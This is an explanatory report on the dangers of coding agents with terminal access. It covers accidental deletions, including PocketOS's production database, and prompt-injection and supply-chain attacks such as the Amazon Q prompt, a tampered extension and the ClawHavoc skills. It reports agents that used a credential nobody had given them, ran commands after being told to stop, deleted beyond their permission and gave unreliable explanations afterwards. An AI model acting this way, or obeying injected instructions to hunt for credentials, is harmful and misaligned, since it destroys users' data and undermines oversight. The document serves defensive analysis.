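# Risks of giving local AI coding tools access to the terminal: deleted files, stolen browser cookies and hijacked sessions

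## What a coding agent with a terminal can reach

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a task. A person describes the task in ordinary words, and the agent works out the steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor. Many developers run these programs on their own computers and give them access to the shell, the program that interprets and runs text commands. The terminal is the window where a person would type the same commands. With access to the shell, an agent can install software, run a test, contact a server or delete a folder.

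Developers want coding agents to have terminal access because the agents are not much use without it. But between July 2025 and December 2026, agents deleted files and databases that people needed, attackers hid malicious code in agents and their add-ons, and one criminal campaign used an agent to copy the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. To follow these cases, a reader needs to know how a command gets from the model to the machine and what it can access there.

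### From a request to a running command

On its own, a language model only produces text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle OpenAI built for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, including the shell. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. A shell request is a short piece of structured text that gives the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can then request another command. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool request. A single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool requests.

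Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. The model's first reply is a request to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. Before the command runs, Claude Code checks it against its rules and, in Manual mode, shows a box with the description "Run the test suite", the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve every later command that begins the same way, or refuse. Some boxes also offer to hand future decisions to an automatic reviewer.

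Once the user agrees, Claude Code passes the command to the shell. The shell finds and starts the program npm, which looks up what "test" means in this project and runs the tests. Three of them fail. Claude Code sends the output back to the model, which requests the contents of two files, then an edit to one of them, then `npm test` again. All three now pass, and the model writes a closing message.

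The check in the middle of this sequence applies to the text of the command, which can be a poor guide to what the command will do. `npm test` is written the same way in every JavaScript project, but the project's own files determine what it runs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they tested attacks on coding agents in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. Removing an agent's direct access to the terminal did not fully stop the attacks, because the agent could still write harmful instructions into source files that a developer would later run during normal work.

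Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, and the model cannot change them by what it writes. An instruction such as "never delete anything outside this folder", whether the user types it into the conversation or saves it in a project's instruction file, influences which commands the model tries to run but not which ones Claude Code allows. When a rule blocks a command, the model receives the rejection as the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not continue.

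Many users no longer see an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

### The rights of the person logged in

An operating system decides what a program may do largely by which user account started it, so a command from an agent normally has the same rights as one the user types. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. But Anthropic says this boundary is only a prompt, and that a shell command, once the user approves it, can write anywhere the user's account can.

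On a developer's computer that takes in a good deal:

- The project itself, including recent changes that may exist nowhere else.
- The rest of the home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and most stored credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, key or token.
- SSH keys, small files that let their holder log in to servers and often change the code in shared repositories.
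- Cloud credentials, such as those for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which may open up a company's servers and databases. Damage there is harder to take back. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that it cannot do the same for a remote database.
- Access tokens for services such as GitHub, where developers keep their code, and npm's public registry, from which other developers download packages. A thief with the right npm token can publish software in the victim's name.
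- Browser data, meaning history, saved passwords and cookies.

Ordinary user rights don't include administrator rights, so a command usually cannot replace parts of the operating system unless the user enters a password. This protects the operating system better than the user's data, because nearly everything on the list belongs to the user's own account.

### Why a stolen cookie can stand in for a password

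A session cookie is valuable to a thief because a web server accepts it as proof that the user is logged in. The server needs this proof because it treats each browser request separately and has no built-in way to link requests from the same person. When the user logs in with a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from a phone, the server checks them, creates a long random value, records which account it belongs to, and sends it to the browser. The browser stores this value as the session cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site.

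After a user logs in, the site recognizes them by a session cookie instead of the password and second factor. Someone who copies the cookie to another computer can send requests with it, and the server will usually treat them as the user's own. Using someone else's session cookie or token to act as that person without logging in is called session hijacking. Access lasts until the session expires, the user logs out or the service cancels the session, which can take weeks on some sites. Changing the password ends open sessions at some services but not at others. Browsers encrypt stored cookies, and some newer schemes tie a cookie to one device, with mixed success so far.

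Command-line programs also store login tokens, which keep a user signed in much as browser cookies do. On Linux, for example, Claude Code stores its login tokens in a file that only the user's account can read. This keeps out other people with accounts on the same computer but does little to stop a command that runs as the user.

Criminals were stealing this kind of data well before coding agents existed. An infostealer is malware that collects cookies, passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from a computer and sends them to an attacker. The Hacker News (2026) described a recent one that infects Apple computers when the victim is tricked into running a command. It then shows a fake system dialog and collects credentials, browser data, session cookies and the contents of the keychain, Apple's password store. None of this requires AI. An infostealer and a coding agent running under the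 same user account start with much the same access, but they differ in the instructions they carry out.

### Four routes to harm

Those instructions can go wrong in four ways. Strictly, an "unvetted" tool is a tool or add-on whose origin, contents and permissions its user has not checked. That description fits some of the cases well and others hardly at all, although people often blame unvetted tools for the whole problem. It therefore helps to ask in each case exactly what nobody had checked.

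Sometimes the agent makes a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Neither case involved an attacker, and the developers were using a well-known product, but nobody had examined the individual commands before they ran. A person watching the screen has little chance of stopping a deletion that runs at more than 400 files a second.

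A second route is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. This works because the developer's request, the project's files and any web pages all reach the model as one stream of text. Liu and colleagues argue that current agents have no structural boundary in that stream between instructions to trust and content to treat only as data. They planted instructions in a coding rule file, a document that developers often download to guide an agent's style, then gave the agent a normal task and recorded which commands it ran. Their 314 attack texts covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time.

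Those figures come from 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running models that have since been replaced, so they are a weak guide to how often such an attack would work today. The agents' behavior once misled will probably stay relevant for longer. They searched the disk for AWS credentials and SSH keys. In one test, an agent scanned the entire file system for cloud credentials, then narrowed the search to the home directory because that was inefficient. The attacker only had to state a goal, without planning for such details in advance as someone writing an ordinary malicious script must.

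Attackers have also tried this outside the laboratory. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was meant to get Codex to install a malicious package. In cases like this, the user may have vetted the agent carefully but not the file, web page or stranger's repository it reads.

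The tool or add-on can itself be malicious. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's own marketplace carried a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, the anoni.net community reported. A user who checked only the extension's name and the marketplace would not have noticed the tampering. An Anthropic employee said that the copies on Anthropic's official channels were unaffected. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the extension gathered information about the victim's computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an attacker can get back into the machine. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) also describes it as a lasting backdoor.

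Smaller add-ons get even less scrutiny. A skill is an add-on for an agent, made of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Liu and colleagues note that publishing one requires only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, with no security review. Agents can also connect to outside services through helper programs called MCP servers, and Anthropic states that it does not audit the security of any of them. A skill can combine harmful code with prompt injection, so malicious add-ons and planted text sometimes overlap.

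Finally, an attacker who already has access to a computer can use a legitimate agent to carry out an attack. Patil and Robielos (2026), in *ClickFix campaign targets crypto users with AI coding agent*, identified such a campaign against cryptocurrency users. ClickFix is a trick in which a web page persuades visitors to paste a command into their own computer and run it. In this case, the page showed a fake CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to prove that a visitor is human. KBY Technologies' *ClickFix Campaign Turns OpenCode AI Agent Into a Cookie Thief on Windows* reports that the attack installed a malicious browser extension and a genuine copy of the coding agent OpenCode, which stole cookies without anyone operating it. Checking OpenCode's origin would not have revealed the attack, because the program was authentic. But the victim had not chosen to install it and never saw the task it was carrying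 out.

### The usual defences

A permission prompt, like the box in the `npm test` example, is a request for the user's approval before an agent runs a command. A denylist lists command patterns the agent may not run, but the shell accepts many ways of writing the same command, so a denylist can miss some of them. An allowlist lists command patterns the agent may run without asking. A classifier is a model that evaluates whether a proposed action is harmful and blocks it if so. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a process can reach.

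Approval prompts, command lists and classifiers check commands before they run, and they check only what the agent's model requests. A malicious extension that runs its own code can bypass them, and an attacker who installs an agent can choose its settings. A sandbox restricts the running process, so it still works when a command does more than its text suggests, as long as the process started inside it.

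Vendors differ in how much they restrict commands by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a local computer starts in a sandbox where commands can write only within the working folder and have no network access. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user lists the ones to block.

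## Files and databases deleted by mistake, December 2025 to September 2026

Between December 2025 and September 2026, five developers publicly reported that a coding agent had deleted their files or data during an ordinary task. Four had asked for help cleaning up or copying files, and the fifth had an agent working on a test version of a company's software. None of the accidents involved an attacker.

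Some of the deletions happened because a command used a name that referred to the wrong location. In others, the command named the intended folder, but the agent was wrong about what it contained. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, the agent also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

### How "~" came to mean everything

On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository, a folder that holds a project and its history. According to the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the agent ran this command:

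`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The program `rm` deletes files. The letter r makes it delete folders along with everything inside them, and f makes it do so without asking for confirmation. The first three targets are project folders and fit the request. The fourth is shorthand for the user's home directory, and the shell replaces it with the full path before `rm` starts:

1. Claude Code passes the line to the shell as plain text.
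2. The shell splits the line at the spaces into a program name, a set of options and four targets.
3. The shell looks for targets that begin with a tilde outside quotation marks and puts the path of the home directory in the tilde's place. For a Mac user called Anna, `~/` becomes `/Users/anna/`. The other three targets stay as they are.
4. The shell starts `rm` and hands it the finished list.
5. `rm` looks for the first three targets inside the current folder. The fourth begins with a slash, so `rm` looks for it from the top of the disk, whatever the current folder is.
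6. `rm` deletes each target in turn.

By the fourth step, the shell has replaced the tilde with an ordinary path, so `rm` receives the same input whether someone typed the path in full or the shell produced it. A check on the original text has to account for how the shell will expand the tilde, which is one reason lists of forbidden patterns miss such commands.

The shell expands an unquoted tilde to the home directory with or without a trailing slash, though Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents and uses this case to advertise it, in places blames the slash. Docker's own account of an earlier accident, reported on 28 November 2025, shows that the slash isn't needed. Claude Code had created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it without putting the name in quotation marks, so the shell substituted the path of the real home directory. The blog post *rm rf home* describes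 a person making the same mistake by hand. Quotation marks around a path in a backup script stopped the shell from expanding the tilde, so the script created a folder with that name. The blogger then deleted the folder from habit, without the quotation marks, and lost a whole home directory, including the SSH keys needed to log back in to the server.

Nobody knows why Claude Code added the fourth target in December. Docker offers several guesses, such as that `~/` appeared in that position in the model's training data, but has no evidence for any of them. Willison (2025) and others shared an explanation that Claude generated afterwards from the log. It correctly identified the destructive part of the command, but its only account of the cause was that Claude Code had "accidentally included" it.

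Claude's list of deleted items included the desktop, documents and downloads, the keychain that held the user's saved passwords, and Claude Code's own login. The user asked in the post whether any of this was reversible, and Docker says it was not. Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it is, which lets a recovery program find the contents later, but on a modern Mac the operating system also reports the freed blocks to the solid-state drive, which clears them.

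Many readers assumed that the user had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, although the post does not mention this. Prompts might not have helped. Docker describes an October 2025 report by Mike Wolak, a developer who had left them on. Claude Code ran a deletion that started at the top of the file system. The log showed many refusals for system folders that Wolak's account could not change, but every file the account owned was deleted.

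### A safety test aimed at the real home directory

The shell replaces the tilde with the path stored in an environment variable called HOME. An environment variable is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts, and each of those can change the value it passes on. To test a risky program and leave the real home directory alone, a developer can set HOME to a throwaway folder, provided that the new value reaches the program.

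In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory in a test that involved this variable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* put the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work. According to Guillemot's *Bad news* (2026), agents had been filling `/tmp`, the computer's folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of leftovers. Guillemot asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would later clear. But an agent might stay open for a week and lose files it was still using, so Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. Guillemot told Fable the script looked too complicated.

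Fable responded with an adversarial review, in which a fresh copy of the model looks for faults in the work. Guillemot had not requested one. According to Guillemot, the review set off Fable's safety classifier twice. The session moved to another model, Opus 5, the first time and to the older Opus 4.8 the second time.

A careless clean-up script could delete data outside `/tmp` by following a symbolic link, a small file that points to another place on the disk. To prevent this, Opus 4.8 wrote a deletion script that was supposed to reject any target outside `/tmp`. It then tried to prove that the check worked by running the script on HOME, the user's home directory, and the check failed to block the deletion.

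The main survivors were the AI session logs and `/tmp`, which was still full of the files Guillemot had wanted to clear. Guillemot found it ironic that the script had spared only the junk, but a deletion aimed at HOME would not normally touch `/tmp`, which is outside the home directory.

Tom's Hardware blamed a "fatal variable collision" in its headline. A variable collision occurs when two parts of a program use the same name for different things. In a test like this one, HOME can refer to a decoy folder of worthless files, while everywhere else on the computer it refers to the real home directory. If the test sets the decoy value in one shell and the deletion command runs in another, the command uses the original value. Guillemot's account does not include this detail, so it isn't clear where the two values were mixed up, or whether Opus 4.8 had set up a decoy at all.

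OpenAI had found a closely related fault a month earlier. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, Sottiaux wrote, the model had tried to change the HOME variable to define a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had typically given Codex full access without the sandbox or automatic review switched on.

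It is unclear whether the change of model caused Guillemot's loss. Tom's Hardware reasonably suggests that it might have, since a safety measure passed half-finished deletion code to an older model, which then made the fatal error. But nobody has repeated the task with Fable to see whether it would have done better, and Sottiaux's account of the GPT-5.6 deletions involves no switch between models. A more basic problem was that the test put the real home directory at risk, when a test of a safeguard should do no harm if the safeguard fails.

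Guillemot recovered much of the data. Many of the files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together, "beautifully" in Guillemot's view, from fragments in session logs, `/tmp` and extra working copies of projects. The development environment, which Guillemot had used for years, was lost.

### A profile folder mistaken for a stray backup

Earlier that month, a command containing neither a tilde nor a variable had deleted another developer's home directory. The developer, Reddit user u/Ecstatic-Big5126, had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup on a Windows computer. Windows keeps each user's files in a profile folder such as `C:\Users\anna`. The agent was working in a Unix-style shell, which writes the same path as `/c/Users/anna/`.

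Tom's Hardware suggests that the model expected the Windows form of the path, did not recognize the other form, and misidentified the folder as a backup that it had put in the wrong place. *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users' folders!* (Rocky, 2026) offers a slightly different explanation: the model misidentified the folder as a temporary one because its path began with a slash but did not look like a normal Unix home directory. Both explanations are inferences from what the user posted, and either could be right.

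The command gave the full path of the profile folder in quotation marks, so the shell had nothing to expand and `rm` deleted exactly the folder named. Anyone who knew the computer could have seen from the command what it would delete. The agent could have discovered its mistake by listing the folder's contents first, because a backup it had just made by accident was unlikely to contain the user's desktop and browser data.

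Afterwards the agent wrote, "Sorry, typo." The user complained of losing the entire drive, but Rocky points out that the command covered only the profile folder. Windows and the installed programs were intact, and the computer could still start. Unlike Windows, the lost files could not be reinstalled, and `rm` does not send deleted files to the Recycle Bin. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Rocky reports that the user recovered anything.

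### 48,218 files behind 614 pointers

The September 2026 accident also began with a copy. A developer whom the agent called Craig was repairing software that analyzes historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Craig had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the working originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which Craig called the mirror.

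The fullest account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news site's report on Claude Code deleting 48,000 files. An existing script could not refresh a mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the live project. A junction is a Windows folder entry that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk.

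A program that deletes a folder usually deletes the files in it, does the same in each subfolder, and then removes the emptied folders. When it reaches a junction, it should remove the junction without entering the folder it points to. Claude Code's script treated junctions as ordinary folders and entered them. According to Craig's analysis, it deleted the files in the folders they pointed to and left the junctions themselves in place.

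This kind of mistake is hard to see from the command because the path of a file reached through a junction begins with the mirror's name, even though the file is in the live project. Checking only the text of the path would have shown every deletion as inside the mirror, where deletions were supposed to happen. To detect the problem, the script would have had to use Windows to find each folder's real location. A month before, Opus 4.8 had identified the same hazard with symbolic links on Guillemot's computer.

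The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. Craig took the other 48,218 to be live project files. The run lasted 103 seconds. After the script had finished, Claude Code wrote a message telling Craig to stop and read because it had broken something. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and other reports publicized the message.

Craig had been using Git, the standard program for keeping a project's earlier versions, but Git stores that history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script reached that folder too. InternetUA reports that Git's list of file names survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still show thousands of names but could not restore the files. Craig admitted to having no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*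 describes the file history as unrecoverable.

All these figures come from Craig, whose Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed them. But the mechanism is entirely plausible. It also shows that ten successful tasks are little evidence that an eleventh will succeed if it is the first to involve deleting a folder full of pointers.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

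An agent on a developer's own computer can usually delete files because the user's account can. The PocketOS deletion, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026, happened on a cloud provider's servers, so the agent needed a credential. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor's, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the service used for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, the unit of storage in which the cloud provider Railway keeps a database. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, which contained the live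 data PocketOS's customers used to run their businesses. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Some later accounts get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key and went looking for the backups after deleting the database. But Crane and Railway both state that the provider was Railway. The agent found a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line program, and it did not search separately for the backups. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly attributes the loss to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane describes no such decision. The agent was supposed to be working in staging, and nobody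 at PocketOS knew that the domain token could delete a volume. Advice to keep agents away from production does not help much if users believe they are already doing so.

Crane asked the agent for its reasons, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds."* rightly advises taking such details "with a grain of salt". A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible answer from the conversation, and that answer may not match what caused the action. The request and the token are better evidence, because Railway's account confirms them.

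If the explanation is accurate, the agent was wrong about the state of the system, much as Opus 5 was wrong about the profile folder. If the volume had belonged to staging alone, PocketOS might have lost nothing important and Crane might never have written about it, but the agent would still have exceeded its authority. It had looked for a credential and used a token that was there for a different purpose to make a deletion nobody had requested.

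Crane had given the agent written safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", which agrees with Anthropic's description of how instructions work in Claude Code. Crane also cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent. Docker describes a similar case from shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in January 2026. The investor Nick Davidov gave Cowork permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos.

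Railway gave its side in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that each one gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace or to one project and environment, but admits that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. PocketOS had the broadest kind, which covers a whole account. Both Crane and Abdelwahab are partly right. A token restricted to staging should have kept the request away from production, but none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to a particular action, such as managing domains. Only the separate system for third-party apps is said to offer such detailed permissions.

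Railway also gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it allowed no time to undo one when a program sent the request directly. A customer had lost a volume through a direct request on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. As far as the customer's post shows, no agent was involved. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes while trying to fix a conflict between them. A Railway employee replied that a deletion made this way was immediate and permanent.

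Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. At first, Crane had only a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers came to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could restore the rest of the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Deletions requested by programs can now also be undone for 48 hours.

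### Why nobody can work out a rate

These accident reports cannot show how dangerous coding agents are per session or which model is worst, because the vendors have not published how many sessions ended without trouble.

yurukusa (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Data Loss Crisis*, counted more than 20 reports of lost data in the three days after Claude Code switched to a new default model in April 2026, and called it the worst pace in the program's history. If people ran 100,000 sessions in those days, 20 losses would mean one in 5,000. If they ran ten million, it would mean one in 500,000. The page gives no number of sessions, and its author offers a safety tool to the same worried readers. A new default model also brings a burst of attention, during which people may report losses that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

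Such a count can be too low or too high. Someone who loses three unimportant files probably tells nobody, while a story about an agent that wiped a computer and then apologized can reach the news within a day. Some stories may be exaggerated or invented. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, which tamnd opened about the December case, refused to believe that someone could run an agent and read its logs but not keep a backup. Studies of sessions that a monitor has already flagged give the rate of harm only among suspicious sessions.

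The number of reports about Claude does not show that it is more error-prone than its rivals, because a widely used program will produce more accidents at the same error rate. OpenAI confirmed deletions by GPT-5.6. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that Google's agent Antigravity misread the path of a project subfolder and directed a deletion at the top level of the main drive. The reports can establish that certain errors happen, and the evidence is strongest where a company has confirmed the event, as OpenAI and Railway did.

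### The argument over missing backups

Craig's post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, according to InternetUA, and the bot that summarized them for Reddit described them as unanimous that Craig had ignored basic development practice. SC Media UK reports that developers also criticized the lack of a remote backup. Hacker News commenters had made similar criticisms about the December case, and one noted that Time Machine, the backup program that comes with every Mac, is easy to turn on. Some Railway customers made a similar argument about PocketOS. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine, although others wanted Railway to offer tokens with narrower permissions.

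A backup works whether the loss was caused by an agent, a failed drive or the user's own typing, and developers knew this long before they had agents. Guillemot recovered many files because they were also on GitHub, and Davidov got the family photos back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Sottiaux also found that most of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened after people had given Codex full access and were running it without its sandbox, so users bear some of the responsibility.

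In *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, the blogger claudenews (2026) accepts that Craig should have had a remote copy but argues that a product that can follow a pointer into live data and delete it needs stronger defaults than "hope the user already built a safety net". Many developers would not think of junctions unless one had caused them problems before. The post proposes that agents refuse to touch folders that lead outside the expected workspace unless the user has agreed, and that they ask for clearer confirmation before deleting anything. claudenews writes under a pseudonym and claims no special expertise, but the argument does not depend on expertise.

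The two sides are partly answering different questions. Backups determine how much a user can recover, but whether a request to refresh a copy ends with the deletion of the original depends on how the agent and its defaults work. The user and the vendor can therefore both be careless in the same incident.

Some of the victims did have backups. Craig had a Git history and PocketOS had the volume backups that Railway provided, but both were stored inside what the agent deleted. A commenter on Hacker News had heard of people who lost their backups to a mistaken `rm` because the backup drive was connected at the time. A backup is therefore useful only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it, and a user has to know a fair amount about the system to be sure of that. Crane learned from the accident that Railway kept the backups in the same volume, although Railway had stated this in its documentation.

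Users cannot always choose the safer setting. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Craig may therefore not have been able to simply switch it on. Commenters on Hacker News had different experiences of approving commands. One found it infuriating to approve something every 3 to 15 seconds, while another approved every command and still worked much faster than without an agent. To catch the problem in Craig's case, a person reviewing the command would have had to find the fault inside the script.

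Judging by these five accidents, the reply to the critics is the stronger position for product designers, though the critics give users the right advice. Some users will always lack a good backup, and vendors know this when they choose the defaults. Railway's change, for example, gave every customer a 48-hour grace period, including those who had never read the page about where their backups were stored.

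## Tampered tools and malicious add-ons: Amazon Q and the ClawHub skills

In July 2025 an outsider tried to cause deliberately the kind of deletion that happened by mistake in those accidents. The outsider slipped a prompt into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, meant to make an agent wipe users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. In early 2026 criminals put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the add-on marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The tampered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace followed in October 2026.

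The usual advice after such cases is to vet a tool before installing it. That would probably have been enough for most of the ClawHub skills, because a suspicious reader could see from the instructions that something was wrong. It would have done little for users of the two extensions, who chose the right product and got it from its usual source.

### From a stranger's contribution to an Amazon release

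Amazon Q Developer is available as an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used code editor. The extension's source code is public, so anyone can propose a change to it by submitting a pull request. The change normally has no effect until one of the project's maintainers accepts it.

The attacker got around the maintainers. AWS (2025) explains the first half of the attack in a bulletin on CodeBuild, its service for turning source code into finished software. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) covers the rest. Together they give this sequence:

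1. The attacker submitted a pull request to the public repository.
2. CodeBuild automatically built the proposed version, which meant running a stranger's code before anyone had accepted it.
3. That code copied the memory of the build environment and extracted an access token for the repository. CodeBuild holds such a token because it has to fetch the source code.
4. The token also carried permission to change the repository, so the attacker could add malicious code directly.
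5. Amazon's release process automatically included the new code in version 1.84.0 of the extension, which went out to users.

As at PocketOS, the token could do more than its job required. AWS calls it "inappropriately scoped".

Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the pull request itself contained the destructive commands. If that were right, a more careful reviewer might have stopped the attack. In AWS's account, the attacker used the pull request only to get the token, and no reviewer had to approve what the attacker did next. AWS's account is preferable because AWS had access to its own logs.

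According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the injected code started when the user launched the extension and then tried to call the Q Developer CLI, the terminal version of Amazon's assistant. The attacker could therefore leave finding and deleting files to an agent that already had the user's rights. The criminals behind the OpenCode campaign later used a genuine agent in much the same way.

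### Why Amazon reported no damage

A syntax error (a mistake in the code's grammar) made the call to the Q Developer CLI fail, so the agent never received the prompt.

In a bulletin on 23 July 2025, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification and that no end users were affected. By 25 July it had revised the bulletin to say that customers had received the malicious code, but that the code had been "unsuccessful in executing". *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz on a later flaw, says the payload did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo.

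These statements are consistent because they refer to two different steps. According to the catalogue entry, the extension ran the injected code, but that code failed to reach the agent. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Amazon as the source of the entry.

AWS bases its conclusion that customers were unaffected on an inspection of the code, and does not mention checking their computers. The inspection is good evidence here because every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same error. But the attacker's mistake was the only thing that stopped the prompt. The attacker had already stolen the token, changed the repository and got the change released, and outside researchers alerted AWS. AWS does not report testing what the agent would have done with a working prompt.

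AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It withdrew 1.84.0 and told customers to remove any copies, including other developers' modified versions.

AWS also made CodeBuild's memory harder to copy, and warned that a build runs contributors' code and gives it access to whatever the build environment can reach. It therefore advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. A filter can limit automatic builds to trusted users, but it is easy to get wrong, and Wiz found a weakness of this kind in AWS's own projects. In response, AWS (2026) changed credentials, checked its other open-source repositories, and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had used the weakness.

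### How a text document can carry an attack

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their files, shell and often their email and calendars. The agent reads a skill's text when it needs the skill, and most users get skills from ClawHub.

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. An OpenClaw bot took part in the audit and narrates the report, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated each finding. Koi attributes 335 of the 341 to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

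A ClawHavoc skill offered something ordinary, such as summaries of YouTube videos or a tracker for a cryptocurrency wallet. Its professional-looking documentation listed a "prerequisite", an extra program the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, while Mac users got a link to a web page with an installation script to paste into the terminal. The script displayed an official-looking address while it contacted the attackers' server, which sent back a second script that downloaded and started the malware.

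VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one of these skills, called "Yahoo Finance". VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus engines at once, and none of them flagged the skill because the package held almost no code, only a description and some links. The malware was on other servers, and a password on the Windows archive kept automatic scanners from reading its contents.

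Skills make the old trick of getting people to run a harmful installer more dangerous, because the agent also reads the instructions and is supposed to follow them. An agent with shell access could install the "prerequisite" itself as one of several routine setup steps, and a user who had stopped reading approval prompts might not notice. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such an attack needs no software flaw, because a skill works with the agent's full authority over files, the shell and stored credentials.

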